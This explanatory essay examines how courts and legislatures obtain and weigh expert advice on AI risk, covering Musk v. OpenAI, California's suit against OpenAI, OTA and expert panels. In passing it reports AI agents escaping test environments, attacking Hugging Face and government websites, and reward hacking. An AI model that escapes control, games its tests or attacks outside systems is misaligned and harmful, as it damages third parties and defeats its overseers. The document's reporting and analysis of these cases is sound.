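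The attorneys general objected to both the chapter's content and its authors. The chapter quoted a finding that human influence on warming is "unequivocal", and they said such conclusions would help the people suing oil companies. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote it, both had links to a centre for climate law at Columbia University, and the attorneys general could find no sign that the pair had consulted anyone who disagreed with them.

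The lawyer Nathan Schachtman developed this second objection in Schachtman Law's *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* (2026). Judges have an ethical duty not to research the facts of a pending case outside the parties' evidence, so a guide they are allowed to read has to be scrupulously balanced. Wentz and Horton had published together and, in Schachtman's view, shared a commitment to climate litigation. He also argues that such a commitment can bias people more than money does, a worry that is essentially the insider problem.

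Wentz and Horton replied in Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) that the chapter discussed in detail how confident scientists are about different claims. Outside scientists and judges had reviewed it, as they had every other chapter. Gertner said nobody owes equal time to people who think the Earth is flat. David Faigman, the dean of a law school in San Francisco, said a guide to the measles vaccine needn't include the vaccine's opponents. The attorneys general had suggested consulting the experts behind a 2025 Department of Energy report that played down the dangers of climate change. Many scientists criticised that report, and a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law in issuing it.

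The defenders have a much stronger argument than the critics on whether humans are warming the climate. The critics' argument is stronger on *attribution*, which includes working out how much climate change contributed to a particular flood or heatwave, and how much of the warming came from particular sources. The lawsuits are likely to depend on disputed evidence about attribution, and the drafting went wrong on the same subject.

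In late September the staff of the House Judiciary Committee released emails about the chapter, which Pielke (2026) describes in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. The Academies had first invited Michael Burger to write the chapter. Burger directs the Columbia centre and works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. In March 2023 the committee overseeing the manual decided that, because of his work with the firm, he should not be an author. It also warned Wentz and Horton that bias "might inadvertently surface" in the part on attribution. Burger agreed to step aside but kept contributing "behind the scenes", in his own words. Pielke calculates that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather came, word for word or lightly reworded, from a 2020 article that Burger led.

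Pielke is a committed critic of the chapter, and the committee's Republican leaders had already taken a side. The chapter also acknowledged in a footnote that it drew on the 2020 article. But the emails are hard to dismiss. If the overseers exclude someone for a conflict of interest, readers are entitled to assume that he didn't help write the text, whether or not the text is accurate.

The Center's response was poor too. It could have disclosed Burger's involvement, or kept the rest of the chapter and asked a new group to rewrite the pages on attribution. Instead, it removed the whole chapter without explanation a week after a letter from state officials, which showed other interest groups how to get rid of a chapter they dislike. Wentz warned that sceptics would also cite the removal as evidence that scientists still seriously doubt the basic facts.

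The AI chapter stayed in the manual. In the foreword, Justice Elena Kagan names artificial intelligence as a subject that judges will face in the coming years. If a future edition covered catastrophic risk from AI, its editors couldn't use Gertner and Faigman's defense of a one-sided choice of authors, because there is no consensus for those authors to represent. Two safety researchers from the same institute or two engineers from the same company would be a bad choice. A better chapter would have authors from both sides who mark where they disagree, as *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* did in their joint statement. Judges would learn less from it about who is right, but they could trust it more.

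### Extinction risk in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The first prominent attempt to put the risk of human extinction from AI before an American jury failed, for reasons that had little to do with whether the danger is real. Elon Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell to explain why safety had mattered so much to OpenAI's charitable mission. Russell offered four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology; that it carries substantial risks without more work on understanding and controlling it; that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI anyway; and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

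OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on March 13, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer accepted Russell's academic credentials but argued that he was offering only his personal views. The lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3% a year over ten years, with no scientific basis. If the years were independent, the risk over the decade would be about 10% to 26%. The lawyer also warned that jurors might start worrying about themselves and their families.

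On March 25, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* that Russell, who had studied AI for almost fifty years, was qualified. She admitted his first three opinions over OpenAI's objection that they were irrelevant because he hadn't examined its own safety practices. She found them relevant because the power and risks of AI were directly related to Musk's theory of the case.

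She excluded the fourth opinion on narrower grounds. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court, because the other side can't cross-examine those people. She also applied Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Unsupported figures about the end of humanity could frighten a jury without helping it decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

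The same order shows that a court can admit a very uncertain number. Musk's damages expert estimated that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. The judge found that he had adequately explained his estimate, and said the question was not whether she agreed with him. Unlike Russell, he had done his own calculation, and OpenAI's lawyers could question him about each step.

A witness in court who merely recites the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers will probably meet the same objection as Russell. Someone who helped run the survey would have a better chance, because they could answer questions about the sample, the wording and the low response rate. The judge might still decide that the figure would alarm jurors more than it informed them.

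Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, tried again on April 30. He told the judge that "we all could die because of AI" and that many experts thought so, NTD reported. She answered that Russell could discuss the risks she had found credible. She did not rule out a future federal trial on whether AI has harmed humanity.

Russell testified the following week about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users who become psychotic after growing attached to chatbots, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Musk's side was paying him $5,000 an hour. He also said that the first company to build human-level AI would gain a large and growing lead. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment. Whether a company's product is dangerous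 is a separate question from whether the company kept its promises.

The jury did not get even that far. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Courts often avoid scientific disputes. A plaintiff has to prove specific things, and evidence is relevant only if it makes one of them more or less likely. A deadline, a contract term or a lack of jurisdiction can end the case before the court considers the science. This protects judges from questions they are badly placed to answer, and it is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's victory as a finding that the danger from AI is exaggerated.

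### What should OpenAI have foreseen?

California's suit against OpenAI may be harder to decide without the science. The state filed it in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face that July, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not yet answered the claims at trial.

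To decide what OpenAI should have foreseen, a court has to know what a competent developer understood about these systems in the summer of 2026, which a judge can't learn by reading a contract. The question involves some of the ideas behind the long argument about loss of control, such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut to a good score. The state's experts might say that an agent under pressure to do well on a hacking test was always likely to attack something outside the test. OpenAI's experts might say that researchers knew about cheating on tests but had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack on another company.

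OpenAI's first public response could help either side. A spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But the more widely people knew about the problem before July, the easier it was to foresee. It will matter when the other labs identified it, since several companies disclosed their own incidents only after OpenAI's.

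People also tend to find an event more predictable once they know it happened, and this bias favours the state. Documents from before the break-in are therefore much better evidence than experts' recollections. They could include OpenAI's internal warnings, earlier test results and published forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do. A forecast with a date on it may be more useful in this case than in the argument about extinction, because the event it concerned has now happened.

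A danger can be foreseeable but improbable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose better isolation for a test costs $2 million and a break-in would do $50 million of damage. If an expert puts the chance of a break-in at 1%, the expected loss is $500,000 and skipping the precaution looks reasonable. At 25%, the expected loss rises to $12.5 million and skipping it looks reckless. California isn't suing for carelessness in this strict sense, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's conduct was reasonable would face a similar comparison, and the answer would depend on which expert's probability the judge believed.

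The case is in a state court, so California's rules of evidence apply instead of Rule 702, though they also let a judge exclude speculative expert opinion. A judge will probably decide the main claims without a jury, because the state is asking for penalties and court orders rather than compensation. The fear of alarming jurors, which counted against Russell's fourth opinion, would then matter much less.

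The state can prove its account of the July break-in without showing that AI threatens humanity. In its complaint, the state even mocks "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and blames ordinary carelessness. But it also asks for an injunction, which would limit what OpenAI does next, and it quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If the state uses that warning to justify strict limits on future testing, OpenAI will want to contest it. The judge could avoid the dispute by ordering only what the break-in justifies, such as better isolation and monitoring. An order to stop testing the most capable models would be much harder to justify without deciding how seriously to take the employees' warning.

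## How legislatures get and use expert advice on AI risk

The judge in California's case against OpenAI will hear mostly what the two sides' lawyers choose to present. Legislators, by contrast, can question almost anyone, hire their own scientists or commission a report, and they can do so before anything has gone wrong. But whoever chooses the experts often already has a preferred answer.

### Who chooses the experts

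| Source of advice | Who sets the question | Who chooses the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The committee's chair | The chair, though the minority party usually gets a witness or two |
| Lobbying and model bills | The company or group that pays | The same company or group |
| In-house science office | Members or committees | The office's staff |
| Commissioned panel | Whoever commissions it | Usually the same person, at least for the leaders |

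In the US Congress, a witness usually gets about five minutes for an opening statement, and members then take turns asking questions. A witness explaining the six ideas behind loss of control would have less than a minute for each. Witnesses also submit written statements, but a member with three hearings that day may not read them. Hearings are more useful for making a company answer for itself in public than for explaining a long argument.

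Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) describe lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, because it provides research and drafting that the legislators' own staff are too busy to do. An aide with a week to learn about AI will be grateful for a clear memo, and companies and advocacy groups can afford to write one.

Some lobbyists supply the whole bill. *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found in 2019 that, over eight years, state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law. A specialist may well draft a better bill than an overworked aide, but the legislator who introduces it may not know, as the specialist does, which alternatives the text rules out.

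### An office that belonged to Congress

Congress used to have an in-house alternative. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and put six senators and six representatives in charge, half from each party, so neither party controlled the office's agenda alone. A study went roughly like this:

1. A committee asked for it, and the board decided whether to go ahead.
2. The staff assembled an advisory panel of people likely to disagree, such as scientists, company managers, union officials and campaigners.
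3. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts, but the staff wrote the report, and panel members didn't have to endorse it.
4. Outside experts reviewed the draft.
5. The final report set out several policies Congress could adopt and the likely effects of each, usually without recommending one.

This suits a subject on which experts disagree. The staff could explain a dispute without getting the opponents to sign a joint text, and members of both parties could use the same report. OTA produced about 750 reports. In its last years it had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million.

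Republicans won both houses in 1994 and closed OTA the following September to show that Congress could cut its own spending, although some members of their own party tried to save it. Critics also said the studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for the votes they were supposed to inform. Some conservatives had distrusted the office since 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter thought a near-perfect shield was so unlikely that the government shouldn't base policy on the hope of one. OTA's evenly divided board didn't protect it from resentment over this expert forecast about a technology nobody had built.

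Slowness would be a bigger problem for AI, where a year-old study can describe obsolete models. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could bring the office back by funding it. Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is quicker. It is best known for briefings of about four pages. An adviser or a visiting doctoral student writes each one after interviewing people in universities, government, industry and charities, and outside experts review it before publication. A member of parliament can learn from four pages that experts disagree about losing control of AI, but probably not why they disagree.

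### Do politicians change their minds?

Better advice is useful only if politicians respond to it, and a few experiments have tested whether they do.

The most encouraging study is by Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021), who worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, preferred studies with larger samples, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

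Adam Zelizer (2018) found something similar in an American state legislature. He arranged briefings on pending bills for randomly chosen legislators, who became more likely to cosponsor those bills. He later found that the effect spread to colleagues who shared an office with a briefed legislator. This makes a briefing more influential, but it also means that some legislators acted on a colleague's cue without hearing the evidence.

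Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the argument for them has one step. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) instead chose a subject on which politicians already had strong views. They gave 954 Danish politicians figures on how satisfied people were with public and private providers of a service, and asked which provider did better. The politicians tended to misread the figures when the right answer went against their opinion of privatisation. Giving them more evidence made this bias stronger, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps more evidence gave the politicians more chances to find something that suited their opinion.

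Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) studied how policymakers, practitioners and researchers reacted to results from development programmes. They found that people gave good news more weight than bad news and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Suppose an official expects a tutoring scheme to raise test scores by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds a gain of 6. An official who ignores precision will reach about the same new estimate whether the study's standard error is 2 or 4. With a standard error of 2, the new estimate should be 4, halfway between the two figures. With a standard error of 4, it should be only 2.8, because the study deserves just a fifth of the weight.

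Both biases are a problem for advice about AI catastrophe, which is bad news with very wide margins of error. None of these experiments used a long argument, so they can't show whether a legislator would follow one. The Danish result does suggest that evidence is more likely to influence legislators before the parties have taken sides, and in Washington the parties had largely done so by September 2026.

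### California's expert group

California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 while experts publicly disagreed about it. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it.

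Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even if nobody used them for anything risky, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and asked Li to help lead that work with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

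The governor had just vetoed the bill when he chose one of its best-known critics, and none of its prominent supporters, to advise him on what to do instead. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and finished in June. Given its membership, a sceptical reader could have expected it to favour doing very little. The report's conclusions were less predictable than that, which makes them more informative.

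The group accepted that a government can act before a disaster happens, because simulations, theory and the history of other technologies also count as evidence. They pointed out that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They thought that even between the draft and the final version, evidence had grown both that AI could help novices make weapons of mass destruction and for concerns about loss of control. They also recalled that tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking from the public. They favoured making AI developers disclose more, protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders test models, and collecting reports of incidents.

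The members said they were uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that doing nothing would have extremely serious consequences if they are right. They did not endorse any particular bill, and they advised against using computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, dealt at first with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the final report, he added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. This sequence suggests that the group's advice mattered, though bargaining with the companies mattered too. The new law omitted the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and special liability rules. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits, despite the group's support for independent assessment. They still used computing power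 to define the models covered, but limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also told a state agency to recommend updates every year.

The group made a law possible by finding measures that people could support without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Legislators faced that disagreement again when they had to define a critical incident, and the narrow definition they chose left out the break-in at Hugging Face.

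### Panels for rival camps

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, draws on a much wider group than California's. Where its contributors disagree, it describes the competing positions side by side. According to the first full edition, published in January 2025, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A legislator can learn from this that experts disagree, but not how many contributors hold each view or who they are.

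In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani considers the report the best available synthesis of evidence, but thinks nobody has a proper process for working out what AI researchers agree on. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead writer of the California report, wants NeurIPS to take this on. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

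The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. As Bommasani describes it, the authors try to reach agreement by discussion rather than by voting. If they can't agree, they use a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probabilities ("likely" means at least 66%). They may also describe other interpretations, and they attach comments from authors or reviewers who dissent. A legislator would learn much more from this than from being told that experts disagree.

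But the IPCC had decades of temperature records to work from, and no such record exists for AI that escapes control. Experts in a NeurIPS process would probably agree on narrower matters, such as how reliable a safety test is, and disagree widely about extinction. Reporting both would still be useful. A harder problem is that AI companies fund much of the conference and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could handle this as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review, where a reviewer with a conflict steps aside. But if everyone with a stake in the AI industry stepped aside, the process would lose many of the people who know the most.

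The United Nations now has a body with a similar purpose. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, by 117 votes to 2. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel's annual reports may not prescribe policy. These limits make it hard for one country or company to dominate, but members from many countries can still have read the same papers and hold similar views. The United States voted against the appointments, so Congress, which has more power over the leading AI companies than any other legislature, may give the panel's reports little weight.

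### Warnings reach Congress

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session.

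These members were mostly deferring, since a post on X can fit an argument's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right. It was also predictable that people who chose to work for the same safety-minded company would agree with him. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same lawmaker liked the idea of a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me". Whoever appointed that committee would be choosing the advice that hundreds of their colleagues receive.

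Several Republican senators looked instead at the companies' motives. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that he had heard a lot of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said people had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and it always meant they didn't want competition.

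This is reasonable evidence about motives. Senators know lobbying well even if they know little about neural networks, and Scott was in effect using a base rate from his own career. A lobbying motive explains why a chief executive might exaggerate, but not why Coxon would give up his shares. President Trump went further and called the danger a hoax, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Someone else could take such calls as a sign that the leaders are sincere.

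House Speaker Mike Johnson also thought the warnings were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give up America's lead over China. His point about China concerns the harm a moratorium could do, so it could be right even if the danger is real.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote a letter pressing for a vote on their bill, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. They cited the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had recently broken into websites and other systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Because the testing would produce more evidence, a senator could vote for the bill to find out who is right.

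Hawley chaired a hearing on the break-ins on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists five witnesses: the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; a law professor; and an executive from the cybersecurity company Dragos. They were well qualified to discuss the break-ins, one of which METR had investigated. But three of the five work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, and no prominent sceptic, such as Arvind Narayanan, testified. A senator who wanted to know whether the break-ins make catastrophe more likely would have heard much more from one side than the other.

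Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation, which the company said had arrived only the Friday before. OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Those meetings had no opposing expert to answer the company and no public transcript.

The day before the hearing, the executives met Trump and Johnson behind closed doors at the White House and signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The companies disagreed about what Congress should do. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in Cruz's committee, while Anthropic, many Democrats and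 safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself.

### A bill from Anthropic

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Some critics were shocked by the figure of 50 deaths, although California's law already used a similar one.

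Experts were more worried by the procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Both would require outside evaluators to examine companies' models. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This would affect what the government knows as well as what companies do, because officials would depend on those audits for evidence.

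To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a ban would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not banning the model. A judge who found the experts on each side equally convincing would presumably have to rule against the department, because the department is asking for the order. That might be the right rule for someone who worries most about government overreach, but a legislator could easily miss it in the draft.

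Anthropic told Politico that it had been advocating these policies since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

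The draft does not fit Cruz's theory well. It would require the government to go to court before blocking a model, which a company that wanted the government in charge of everything would be unlikely to propose. Self-interest could still explain the draft, since it would replace several state laws with rules the company wrote itself. Legislators were right to look for a motive, but they could learn more by comparing the draft with the FRONTIER Act and asking who gains from each difference.

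Legislators also depend on companies for basic facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on October 8 and the public the next evening, according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. One official accused the company of "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. Even if that is the whole explanation, the company decided when senators would learn about its incidents, and they had held a hearing on exactly this kind of incident a week earlier.
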